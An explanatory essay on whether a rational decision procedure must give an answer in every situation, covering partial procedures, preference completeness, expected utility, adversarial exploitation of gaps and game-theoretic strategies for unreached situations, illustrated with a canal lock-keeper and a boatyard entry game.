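# Must a decision procedure have an answer for every possible situation?

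## What it means for a decision procedure to cover every situation

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns one of the options available in it. A hospital's triage sheet is a decision procedure, and so is a program that picks chess moves. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Game theory studies choices by several agents when each agent's result depends on what the others choose. Both fields often describe a rational agent as if it had a procedure with an answer for every possible situation, including situations that never arise and, taken literally, situations that nobody has imagined. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether rationality requires this much, and about whether an agent that always has an answer must be able to rank every pair of options.

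Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954) describes a person who decides once, now, on a single plan that covers every contingency. Savage thought this idea "utterly ridiculous" if carried to its extreme, since no one could plan even a picnic that way. He still kept it as the subject of the theory, because he thought people who put off their decisions are applying the same principle to an artificially small problem.

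### Procedures as functions

In mathematical terms, a decision procedure is a function from situations to options. Let X be the set of situations (the domain), and let A(x) be the set of options open to the agent in situation x. The procedure d assigns to x an option d(x) in A(x). It is total if it assigns an option to every x in X, and partial if it leaves some x without one, just as 1/y is a partial function on the numbers because it has no value at y = 0. A situation to which a partial procedure assigns no option is called a gap.

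Suppose a keeper operates a canal lock, a chamber with gates at both ends that raises or lowers boats between two water levels. A gauge shows whether the water above the lock is high, a bell rings if a boat is waiting, and a lamp lights if the machinery seems faulty. Each instrument gives a yes or a no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings. The keeper can leave everything shut, open the sluice (a small gate that lets water run past the lock) or, if a boat is waiting, take it through. Written instructions on the wall cover six of the eight readings.

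| Water high? | Boat waiting? | Fault lamp lit? | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Leave everything shut |
| No | No | Yes | Leave everything shut |
| No | Yes | No | Work the boat through |
| No | Yes | Yes | Leave everything shut |
| Yes | No | No | Open the sluice |
| Yes | Yes | No | Work the boat through |
| Yes | No | Yes | (none) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | (none) |

The sheet covers high water and faults separately, but not together. High water is a reason to let some water through, but a lit lamp is a reason to touch nothing. The sheet has no instruction for two cases in which these reasons conflict.

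Whether a procedure is total depends on its domain. The keeper's sheet is total if the domain is only the first six readings. Anyone can make a procedure total by removing situations from its domain, so the demand for an answer in "every possible situation" is not well defined until someone specifies which situations count as possible.

When the domain is fixed, a computer can easily find gaps. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) studies tables of business rules written in a standard notation. It calls a table complete if every possible combination of inputs triggers at least one rule. Its algorithm treats each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input, and looks for space that no box covers. In the keeper's case, the possible readings are the eight corners of a cube, and no rule covers two of them. The algorithm also looks for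 overlaps, because two rules that give different outputs for the same input do not define a function unless something determines which has priority.

Some rules in decision theory do not narrow the choice to a single option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that theorists often use choice functions, which take the available options and return a non-empty set of admissible ones. An agent still needs a further step, even if only a coin toss, to choose an act from that set.

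A gap in a procedure is also different from an instruction to do nothing, although an onlooker may be unable to tell them apart. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action, and they distinguish this function from the program that implements it. The action may be null, for instance while the agent is still thinking. Every agent's function is therefore total, since doing nothing counts as an action. Even a keeper who stares at the lamp until the bank floods would meet the demand to cover every situation, so the demand is only interesting if it applies to the procedure that produces the behaviour.

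### Options, states and expected utility

Savage defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The keeper's reading is only a partial description, compatible with at least two states. The lamp may be lit because the sluice is about to jam, or because damp has got into the wiring.

An option, or "act" in Savage's vocabulary, is then a function from states to consequences. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Savage treats ignorance about what an option would lead to as ignorance about which state obtains. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, the list of states grows from two to four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer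 to the culinary question.

Accounts of preference usually start from the relation "at least as good as", as the agent judges it. The agent prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. It is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the options are incomparable. The completeness axiom rules out incomparable options. It requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The justification for this axiom is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should always be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

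Indifference and incomparability can feel alike. Savage suggested a rough test for indifference, in which a very small bonus is added to one option to see whether it decides the choice. A lock keeper who is indifferent between two ways of lowering the water will take whichever comes with a free cup of tea. But suppose one option floods the cottages by the towpath and the other drains the canal above the lock, stranding boats and killing fish. The keeper may find neither outcome worse, even if the flood were slightly smaller, in which case the two options are incomparable for the keeper. Savage considered allowing for incomparability and guessed that the idea would prove fruitless, but admitted that only an enthusiastic attempt could show this.

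The standard rule for choosing when the state is unknown is to maximise expected utility. It needs a probability p for each state and a utility u for each consequence, that is, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option A over states S₁ to Sₘ is

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(A, Sₘ),

and the rule is to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

One of the keeper's gaps is the case where the water is high, there is no boat, and the lamp is lit. Opening the sluice has a utility of 100 if the lamp is a false alarm, because the water goes down, and 0 if the fault is real, because the sluice jams open and the canal drains. Leaving everything shut causes a moderate flood in either state, which has a utility of 60. If the keeper puts the chance of a real fault at 0.3, opening the sluice has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which is better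 than 60. At a chance of 0.5 it drops to 50, and the keeper should leave everything shut. The two options are equal at a chance of 0.4. A keeper who cannot compare the flood with the drained canal has no single set of utilities to use, and so cannot calculate which option is better.

### Three senses of completeness

The word "complete" can mean that a procedure is total, that preferences rank every pair of options, or that a list of states leaves nothing out. Textbook models tend to have all of these properties. Thoma's *Decision Theory* sets up a decision problem with states that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Savage assumes that the person's preferences over acts are complete and transitive (if h is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as f, then h is at least as good as f). He proves that any finite set of acts then contains at least one act that the person ranks at least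 as high as every other. With a way of breaking ties, "choose a top-ranked act" is therefore a total procedure for finite sets of options. But the lock shows that some of these properties can hold without the others.

A procedure can be total even when the preferences and information behind it are incomplete. If someone adds the line "In any other case, leave everything shut" to the bottom of the sheet, all eight readings have an answer. The keeper may still be unable to compare a flood with a drained canal, and the readings still omit much that matters, such as whether somebody has fallen into the chamber.

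A keeper can also have complete preferences without having a procedure that covers every situation. Suppose the keeper can rank any two available options, whatever the instruments show, but follows a rule to do what is written on the wall. None of the six lines on the wall covers high water with a lit lamp, so the procedure gives no output in that case. The keeper's ranking could fill the gaps, but the procedure doesn't use it. Ranking the options also doesn't add the possibility of a person in the chamber to the list of states.

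If the instruments never err and only the three facts they report bear on the choice, then the eight readings are an exhaustive list of states. But the sheet still has two gaps, and the keeper may still be torn between the flood and the drained canal.

On an ordinary canal, the list of readings can lump together states that call for different choices. For example, "high water, no boat, lamp lit" covers the chamber both with and without a person in it. The list can also miss a case. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, point out that if a program has a rule for inputs above 5, it needs a rule for inputs of 5 or less and another for no input. If each of the keeper's three instruments can show yes, show no, or be dead, there are 27 possible readings, and the sheet has 21 gaps instead of two.

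Jaffe and Leveson distinguish internal completeness, which an engineer can check from the specification alone, from external completeness, which depends on knowing what the system is for. In one of their examples, a mechanical malfunction produced accelerations that an aircraft's flight-control computer was not programmed to handle, and the aircraft went out of control and crashed. If the designers had written down a limit on acceleration, an internal check would have forced them to specify what happens beyond it. An internal check can't help when the designers are unaware of a possibility, because nothing in the specification refers to it.

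### Standards and procedures

Expected utility can serve as a standard for judging afterwards whether a choice was rational, or as a procedure the agent uses to choose. Thoma notes that it might be a good standard but a bad procedure if most people calculate poorly and do better with simple rules of thumb. Simon makes a similar distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

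Simon's example is the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns. The standard has an answer for every list, because the number of possible trips is finite and at least one must be shortest. But twenty towns allow about 60 million billion round trips, too many to check one at a time. For such problems, Simon wanted a theory of efficient methods for finding good solutions rather than a theory of the best solutions.

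A gap may therefore lie in the procedure, in the standard, or in both. When the keeper has clear utilities and puts the chance of a fault at 0.3, the standard favours the sluice by 70 to 60, but the sheet has no line for the case. When the keeper finds the two disasters incomparable, the standard may not determine an answer, although the sheet could still contain a line for that reading.

### A weak and a strong form of the demand

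A decision procedure covers every situation in the weak sense if it returns some option in every situation in its domain. It does so in the strong sense if the agent also has adequate reason to choose the option it returns. That option need not be uniquely best, since either of two tied options will do. It also need not turn out well, since a choice made on good evidence can be justified and still have a bad outcome.

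The weak form is easy to satisfy. Jaffe and Leveson call a set of rules logically complete if the rules' conditions, joined by "or", are always true, so that some rule applies whatever happens. They add that as few as two rules can achieve this. "If the water is high, open the sluice; if it is not, leave everything shut" covers all eight of the keeper's readings, but it never lets a boat through, and when the water is high it opens the sluice whether or not the lamp is lit. These rules can be written without comparing options, so the weak form cannot by itself require a complete ranking. It is much less obvious whether the strong form does.

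Real software also fails in this way. Jaffe and Leveson report that British air traffic controllers adopted a program written for American centres, and that the program's designers had not allowed for zero longitude. The computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. It produced an output for the new situation, but the output was wrong.

The keeper's extra line, "in any other case, leave everything shut", meets the weak form. Whether it meets the strong form depends on facts that are not on the sheet. If the lamp is right half the time, the line gives the better option for the reading with no boat waiting. Someone who added the line for that reason has a justification, but someone who added it only to fill the space does not, even though their sheets are identical.

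## The case for having an answer everywhere

Adding a catch-all line to the keeper's sheet is easy, but it is harder to say why rationality would require such a line or something better. One argument starts from the fact that an agent always does something, another from what people need when they build agents, and a third from opponents who look for gaps in a procedure.

### The forced-choice argument

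1. In every situation an agent does something, even if it only stands still.
2. If the agent's procedure has a gap there, something other than the procedure settles what the agent does.
3. A rational agent does not leave its choices to accident.
4. Therefore a rational agent's procedure has no gaps.

*Decision theory*, an entry by Ruby and others on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument's starting point: "something has to be done, even if that something turns out to be nothing".

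Not every choice is forced in this way. In *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James (1896) pointed out that a person told to go out either with an umbrella or without one can stay at home, and a person told "either love me or hate me" can remain indifferent. But "either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because there is no third option. Similarly, a keeper told to open the sluice or work a boat through can do neither, but must either open the sluice or not open it. The claim that an agent always does something is therefore safe if the list of options covers everything the agent could do, and adding "do nothing" is usually enough to ensure that.

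The step from "not the procedure" to "accident" is weaker. When the water is high and the lamp is lit, the keeper may panic or do whatever the loudest bystander shouts, but may also act on thirty years' experience of that lamp, which could be a better guide than the instructions on the wall. Someone could reply that this experience is part of the keeper's procedure too. But then every agent's procedure is total, for the same reason that Russell and Subramanian's agent function is, and nobody would have to change anything to satisfy the conclusion.

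Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only the weak form of the demand. Its premise is that a choice shouldn't be left to accident, but a person could fill the two empty lines on the sheet by throwing darts at a list of options, and that earlier accident would still determine the keeper's response.

### The builder's argument

1. A decision theory is a set of instructions for building an ideal agent.
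2. Where the theory gives no answer, the builder does not know what to build.
3. Instructions that leave the builder in that position are defective.
4. Therefore a decision theory without defects has an answer for every situation.

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wants decision theory to provide "an instruction for building an ideal agent" that covers even problems in which, whatever the agent settles on, some alternative then looks better. On one approach to these problems, the agent should finish deliberating with a certain probability for each of its possible acts. Schwarz finds this unsatisfying because it connects the agent's beliefs and desires only to further beliefs, about what it will do, and not to what it does, which a builder needs to know.

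Schwarz's version is more modest than the numbered one, since the instruction only has to cover "as many cases as possible". Schwarz lists several responses a theorist could give when no option meets the usual requirements: rationality forbids every option, the theory gives no verdict, it is indeterminate which options are permissible, or some backup rule picks among them. Only a backup rule would give the builder something to use, but Schwarz is not sure it is the right response.

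Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make a stronger demand in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. They worry about machines that meet situations beyond their programmers' experience and imagination, and they don't think testing is enough. In one of their examples, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

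Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action "in all settings". Nobody could run this procedure. Its purpose is to show that someone understands the problem before they design ways to approximate the solution. In the terms used earlier, it is a standard, and a gap in it would leave the builder with nothing to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein are also asking for the strong form, since the procedure must identify the best action and not just output some action. But their proposal can't show that the strong form requires a complete ranking, because they assume for simplicity that a utility function describes the agent's preferences, and such preferences are already complete.

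The strength of the builder's argument depends on what decision theory is for. Philosophers use expected utility theory to guide choices and to judge them afterwards. Thoma describes a third use, inferring a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour.

A builder's needs are closest to those of an agent who wants guidance, but a judge's are different. If the flood and the drained canal really are incomparable for the keeper, a judge who says that reason favours neither has given a correct verdict, and the theory behind it is not defective. Someone who interprets behaviour loses something when the theory gives no answer, because the keeper's choice then reveals nothing about what the keeper wants. But this loss occurs only where there is behaviour to interpret.

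Thoma notes that a theory meant to guide action should be efficient to apply, so a theory could cover more situations yet become less useful as a guide.

*coherent care*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against a version of the view that builders and judges are asking different questions. On this version, some theories are about which act is best and others are about which policy is best, so the two kinds of theory do not conflict. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation. If the essay's argument succeeds, a philosopher cannot dismiss the builder's complaint just by saying that decision theory was never about building anything.

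Choosing a whole policy might seem to guarantee an answer everywhere. It does guarantee an output, but the theory may leave part of the policy open. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x, and let u(x, a) be the expected utility of doing a in that situation. In the simplest case, the expected utility of a policy π over situations x₁ to xₙ is

EU(π) = p(x₁)·u(x₁, π(x₁)) + … + p(xₙ)·u(xₙ, π(xₙ)).

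A situation with probability zero adds nothing to a policy's expected utility, whatever the policy does there. If the keeper is certain that the lamp never lights when the water is high, a policy of opening the sluice if both happened scores the same as a policy of keeping it shut, as long as the two agree elsewhere. Maximising expected utility can therefore leave a set of tied policies, and choosing between them requires another criterion.

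Choosing act by act does not avoid the problem. To decide what to do in situation x, the keeper needs the probability of a real fault given x. The usual definition of that probability divides by p(x), so it gives no result when p(x) is zero. Either way, the builder has to get the missing part of the policy from outside the theory.

### The adversary's argument

1. Some opponents know an agent's procedure, including its gaps.
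2. Such an opponent can steer the agent into a gap.
3. What the agent does in the gap suits the opponent better than a considered answer would.
4. Therefore an agent with gaps does worse than it would without them.

Suppose a vandal has read the keeper's sheet and wants to flood the towpath. On a day with high water and no boat waiting, the vandal shorts a wire, which turns on the fault lamp. The machinery still works, so opening the sluice would have a utility of 100. But the keeper finds no instruction, hesitates, and leaves everything shut, which causes a moderate flood with a utility of 60.

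The catch-all line "leave everything shut" would not have helped, because the vandal could cause the same flood if the keeper obeyed it. An instruction to open the sluice would defeat this vandal, but under that instruction a vandal who could actually jam the machinery would drain the canal and reduce the keeper's utility to 0. The keeper gains from filling a gap in the instructions only if the new answer is harder to exploit than what the keeper would have done without it.

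Soares and Fallenstein describe two blackmail cases in which the blackmailer exploits an answer that the victim's decision procedure gives, rather than a situation where it gives none. In both, the victim is a wealthy program that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer is an honest researcher who has the program's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly.

In the first case, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the program $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million if asked. If there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse, the researcher sends a message asking for the money. The researcher explains all this in the message but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

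Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent does it. Given that the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The theory therefore recommends paying, although the payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened. A program that would pay receives the message 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

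In the second case, the researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost both sides at least $150 million unless the program wires $100 million within a day. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, so once the virus is out, it recommends paying, because paying leads to the smaller loss. But the researcher is very cautious and releases the virus only when sure of being paid, so a program that would refuse never faces the threat.

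A program with no rule for ransom demands would also be safe from this researcher if it does nothing when no rule applies. The researcher would read the code, see that the program would not pay, and keep the virus. So an opponent who knows about a gap in the rules does not always gain from it.

The argument also depends on how much control the opponent has over which situations arise. Decision theory's best-known model of exploitation, the money pump, gives the exploiter a great deal of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but prefers A to C. Starting with A, the victim swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays to get A back. The exploiter needs to have the right goods and offer them in the right order. Weather and worn machinery can also put a keeper in a situation the procedure doesn't cover,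 but an opponent with enough control can choose the one that will do the most harm.

Some opponents can fake a situation as well as steer the agent into one. For example, suppose a program plays a repeated game by tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Its true record could never show it defecting a hundred times against an opponent who always cooperated. But anyone who can tamper with its memory can give it that record, and the program will respond to it.

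*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* raises the question of how a commitment about an impossible situation could mean anything, and suggests defining the decision procedure over sequences of observations instead. This is sensible for any agent that people may try to deceive. It also makes having an answer everywhere more demanding, since the agent now needs a response to evidence of things that can't have happened.

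### Objections and replies

Many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this as a reason to doubt the completeness axiom, and it counts equally against a duty to have a procedure that covers every situation. On this view, a keeper who has never formed a judgment about high water and a lit lamp has not made a mistake.

Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, reply that an agent's preferences need only be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing comparisons can be filled in without breaking any other rule of rationality, such as transitivity. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but has never compared tea with milk. Ranking tea above milk fills the gap. If the same person also prefers milk to water and water to tea, the gap can't be filled, because transitivity now puts milk above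 tea as well. The requirement therefore permits a gap as long as the person's existing preferences leave a coherent way to fill it.

A defender of the forced-choice argument can add that the keeper may withhold judgment but cannot avoid acting. That is true, but the strong form requires a judgment.

Another objection is that a gap does no harm if the agent never reaches it, which seems right for a lock on a quiet canal. A keeper who freezes instead of opening the sluice when the chance of a real fault is 0.3 gives up 10 units of expected utility. If that reading comes up once in a thousand days, the average loss is 0.01 units a day, and if it never comes up, there is no loss.

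The argument that rare situations can be ignored is less convincing when nobody can estimate how often a situation will arise, as with the unimagined situations that worry Soares and Fallenstein. A vandal can also make a reading that normally comes up once in a thousand days occur every week. An answer can matter even if the situation never arises, since a program that would refuse to pay a ransom can deter people from demanding one. Savage also thought that answering imaginary choices could help people catch inconsistencies in their preferences.

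The objection I would expect from an engineer is that a bad answer can be worse than an obvious gap.

If the sheet has no line for a reading, the keeper at least knows that its writer did not think of that case, and can telephone the canal engineer. With a catch-all line, the keeper would not get that warning.

Evidential decision theory can also fail to give an answer. In a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description already fixes which act the agent will take, so every other act has probability zero, and the theory cannot evaluate those acts without dividing by zero. One repair is to make the agent unsure of what it will do. But Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse option, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had corrupted it, in which case it would pay a large sum to be reset. The better option can then look worse, so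 the repaired rule may give a wrong answer where the original gave none.

A defender of total procedures can reply that "telephone the engineer" is also an answer. If the keeper has that option, a sheet that ends with it is total and keeps the warning. This works if somebody picks up and the delay does little harm. While the telephone rings, the sluice stays shut and the water keeps rising, so the keeper is in effect following the old catch-all line.

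The procedure must also be able to detect a case its designers left out. The air traffic program that folded Britain at the Greenwich meridian could not request help, because nothing in it marked zero longitude as unusual.

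## Plans for situations that are never reached

A lock keeper loses nothing by leaving a reading off the sheet if it never comes up. In a game, such an omission can matter, because other players decide what to do partly by considering how someone would respond to a situation, and their decision may prevent that situation from arising. Game theorists define a strategy, one of their basic concepts, as a plan with an answer for every situation.

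### Strategies as complete plans

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, wanted a theory of rational behaviour to give each participant rules for every situation that could conceivably arise. They called such a set of rules a strategy. They also considered the objection that if everybody behaves rationally, only one sequence of situations will occur, so rules for the others look like wasted effort.

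They had two replies. First, many games involve chance, so even perfectly rational players will end up in many different situations, some of them far from what they hoped for. Second, other people may behave irrationally. Suppose a theory recommends rules that work well as long as everyone follows them. The recommendation would look doubtful if somebody could gain by breaking the rules while hurting those who kept to them. Checking for this requires working out how the rule-keepers would respond.

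Both replies concern what chance or other people might do to a player. The modern definition also requires instructions for situations that the player's own plan rules out, and neither reply explains why. *Sequential Games*, part of a game theory textbook, defines a strategy as a complete plan with an instruction for every history, meaning every sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. This includes histories "inconsistent with the plan itself".

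An information set is a set of histories that the player who has to move cannot tell apart, and a strategy gives one action for each information set. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses a Cold War crisis in which the United States either escalates or backs down, and then the Soviet Union does one or the other. If the Soviet leaders see the American move, they have two information sets and 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. If they must move without seeing it, they have one information set and two strategies. When they can see the move, "escalate if the United States backs down" is not a strategy, because it gives no action for the case where the United States escalates. A strategy is therefore a total procedure whose domain is the player's information sets, provided the players can list those sets.

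The number of strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of actions available at each of that player's information sets. Milchtaich, in *Polyequilibrium* (2019), analyses a version of the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. Whoever stops at turn k receives 2ᵏ, and the other player receives a third as much. Suppose there are six turns and the second player must stop at the last one. The first player moves at turns 1, 3 and 5, with two options each time, and so has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies, but an onlooker could distinguish only four ways for that player to behave.

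| Course of play | Strategies (S = stop, C = continue) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at turn 1 | SSS, SSC, SCS, SCC | 4 |
| Continue once, then stop at turn 3 | CSS, CSC | 2 |
| Continue twice, then stop at turn 5 | CCS | 1 |
| Never stop | CCC | 1 |

The four strategies that begin with S differ only in what the player would do at turns 3 and 5. The player's first move prevents the game from reaching those turns, so all four strategies produce the same result whatever the opponent does. With ten moves instead of three, the player would have 1,024 strategies but only 11 courses of play.

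### Threats that nobody carries out

Suppose a family runs the only boatyard on a canal, and a newcomer is thinking of opening another. If the newcomer enters, the family can start a price war or share the trade. The table gives the newcomer's payoff first and the family's second.

| | Family would fight | Family would share |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Newcomer enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

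If the family plans to fight and the newcomer expects this, the newcomer does best to stay out. The family then gets 2, whatever it planned to do if the newcomer entered. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for the newcomer to enter and the family to share.

The newcomer may stay out even without being certain of a price war. If the newcomer thinks the chance of one is q, the expected payoff from entering is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q, which is below zero when q is more than one half. The family's planned response to a second boatyard can therefore decide whether anyone builds one, even though the family never has to carry it out. If the family had no plan for this case, the newcomer would have to guess, and the family's income would depend on the guess.

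The family would have no reason to carry out the threat, because once the newcomer has opened, fighting gives the family −1 and sharing gives it 1. In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to exclude such threats. A subgame is a part of a game that begins at a point the players can identify and contains everything that can follow from it. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The family's decision after the newcomer enters is a subgame with one player, whose only best choice is to share. The equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out for fear of a price war is therefore not subgame perfect.

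Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) also illustrates the idea with a game about keeping out a competitor. Another of its examples is the nuisance suit, a meritless lawsuit brought in the hope of a settlement, where a party can make a threat credible by sinking costs early. The family could instead bind itself by signing a contract to pay a third party 3 units if it ever shares the trade. Sharing would then give it −2, so fighting would be its best response. The newcomer would stay out, and the family would never pay the penalty.

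Working backwards gives the subgame perfect equilibrium of the centipede game. At turn 5 the first player gets 32 by stopping and 64/3, or about 21, by continuing, so the first player would stop. Expecting this, the second player would rather stop at turn 4 and get 16 than get a third of 32 at turn 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player stops at once with a payoff of 2. The calculation starts from what the first player would do at turn 5, even though play never reaches that turn.

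A Nash equilibrium can include a bad response to a situation that is never reached, as long as that response gives nobody a reason to change strategy. The family meets the weak form of the demand if it has any response to a newcomer. Subgame perfection is closer to the strong form, because it also requires the family to have adequate reason to choose that response if a newcomer arrives.

### Planning for mistakes

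Subgame perfection does not settle what a player should do in some unreached situations. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich 2023) describes a game in which the first player can leave with a sure payoff, go left, or go right. If the first player stays, the second player must choose l or r without seeing which way the first player went. The second player gets 1 for matching the direction (l for left, r for right) and 0 otherwise. The first player gets 2 if the second player chooses l and 0 if the choice is r, regardless of direction.

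Let the sure payoff for leaving be 1. If the second player would choose r, the first player should leave, and the second player never has to choose. If the first player unexpectedly stayed, r would be a good choice if the first player went right and a bad one if the first player went left. The first player's strategy does not determine how likely each is, because it gives staying a probability of zero. Subgame perfection does not determine whether r is a good choice either. No subgame starts at the second player's move, because the second player cannot tell which of two points the game has reached.

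Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced a stricter test for equilibria to deal with such difficulties. The test assumes that each possible move has at least a tiny chance of happening by mistake. An equilibrium of the original game passes if it is the limit of equilibria of the games with mistakes as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players never forget what they knew or did.

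In the boatyard game, suppose the newcomer means to stay out but has a small chance ε of entering by mistake. The family's expected payoff is

2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε if it would fight, and

2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε if it would share.

Sharing is better by 2ε, however small ε is. The two plans tied without mistakes for the same reason that a reading with probability zero adds nothing to the value of the keeper's policy. Mistakes give every situation a positive probability, which breaks the tie.

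Trembles also give players a reason to plan for situations that their own plans rule out. Someone who intends to stop at turn 1 of the centipede game might continue by accident, and would then need to know what to do at turn 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not give this reason in their replies.

Game theorists disagree about how far players should allow for their own errors. In *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, Blume and Meier (2019) discuss a concept in which each player assumes that others might, with tiny probability, make mistakes but that she won't. Suppose a player can take 10 now, or wait and then choose between 10 and 0. If she is sure she will choose correctly later, waiting is just as good as taking 10 now. If she has a one in a thousand chance of choosing wrongly, waiting is worth 9.99. Blume and Meier find it odd for a player to wait when mistakes are possible, since she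 could secure her preferred payoff at once.

Assuming that a player made a mistake doesn't always determine what a good response is. In the game with the sure payoff, the second player should choose r if an accidental move to the right is more likely than one to the left, and l if it is less likely. The first player's decision to leave then depends on which of two almost impossible accidents is more probable. Milchtaich objects that beliefs about unreached situations can be largely arbitrary, and proposes a stricter rule. A theory may exclude an action only if some other action in the same situation does at least as well under every belief that is consistent with the players' strategies. A belief is consistent if it explains how the players reached the situation with no more departures from their strategies than necessary. The belief that the first player went left and the belief that the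 first player went right are both consistent, since each involves a single departure, so the theory can exclude neither l nor r.

Mistakes can also be a poor explanation of what has happened. If the first player in the centipede game continues at turn 1 and again at turn 3, the second player may doubt that these were two unrelated slips. The first player could be gambling on reaching turn 6, where even the smaller share is more than ten times what stopping at once would have paid. In that case, the response that would be right after a slip may be wrong.

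### Rubinstein's objection

In everyday speech, somebody who intends to stop at turn 1 has a complete plan, even if it includes nothing about turn 3. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a strategy does not fit how game theorists use the term. If a strategy were only a plan of action, it would not need instructions for positions that the plan itself rules out. Rubinstein prefers to see an equilibrium strategy as a plan together with the considerations that support its optimality.

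On this reading, the instructions for turns 3 and 5 describe what the second player expects the first player to do on those turns. The second player needs that expectation to decide whether to stop at turn 2, and the first player needs to anticipate that decision to decide whether to stop at turn 1. Slantchev gives a similar explanation of a version of the Cold War game in which the Soviet Union first chooses to make a threat or keep quiet. Keeping quiet may be best only because of what would follow a threat, and that depends partly on how the Americans expect the Soviet leaders to respond.

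If the extra instructions are other people's beliefs, then a missing one is not a gap in the player's own procedure. The player couldn't fill it by choosing something, either, because the first player can decide to stop but not what the second player expects. This is a problem for the standard analysis, which treats the whole strategy as something a player chooses. *Sequential Games* explains the idea behind that treatment as each player giving a strategy to a trustworthy agent or coding it into a machine. In a program, the line about turn 3 is a real instruction even if it never runs.

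Rubinstein's objection does not apply to the boatyard game, because the family's plan does not rule out a second boatyard. The newcomer decides whether one opens. The objection therefore supports a weaker requirement, that a plan should cover every situation that chance and other people could bring about while the player follows it. Under this requirement, the first player in the six-turn game has four plans to choose from instead of eight.

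A defender of longer plans can reply that, to work out that stopping now is best, a player may have to consider what continuing would lead to, including the player's own later moves. But sometimes a rough comparison is enough. If stopping yields 100 and nothing later in the game could yield more than 50, the player can stop without deciding anything about later turns.

### Leaving some moves open

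Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* generalizes this kind of shortcut. A polyequilibrium assigns each player a set of strategies instead of a single one. For any strategy outside a player's set, the set must contain one that does at least as well against every combination of strategies from the other players' sets. A prediction about the game holds in the polyequilibrium if it is true for every combination of strategies from the players' sets.

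Suppose that in the game where the second player chooses l or r, the first player's sure payoff for leaving is 3 instead of 1. Staying gives the first player at most 2, so leaving is best whatever the second player would do. There is then a polyequilibrium in which the first player leaves and the second player's choice is open, and it still predicts exactly how the game will go.

The boatyard game doesn't allow the same treatment, because whether a gap is harmless depends on the payoffs. If the newcomer stays out and the family's response is left open, the family might share, and entering would then give the newcomer 1 instead of 0. The newcomer's set contains only staying out, so it has no adequate substitute for entering. But if the canal had so little trade that sharing it would give the newcomer −0.5, staying out would be best against either response, and the theorist could leave the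 family's plan blank.

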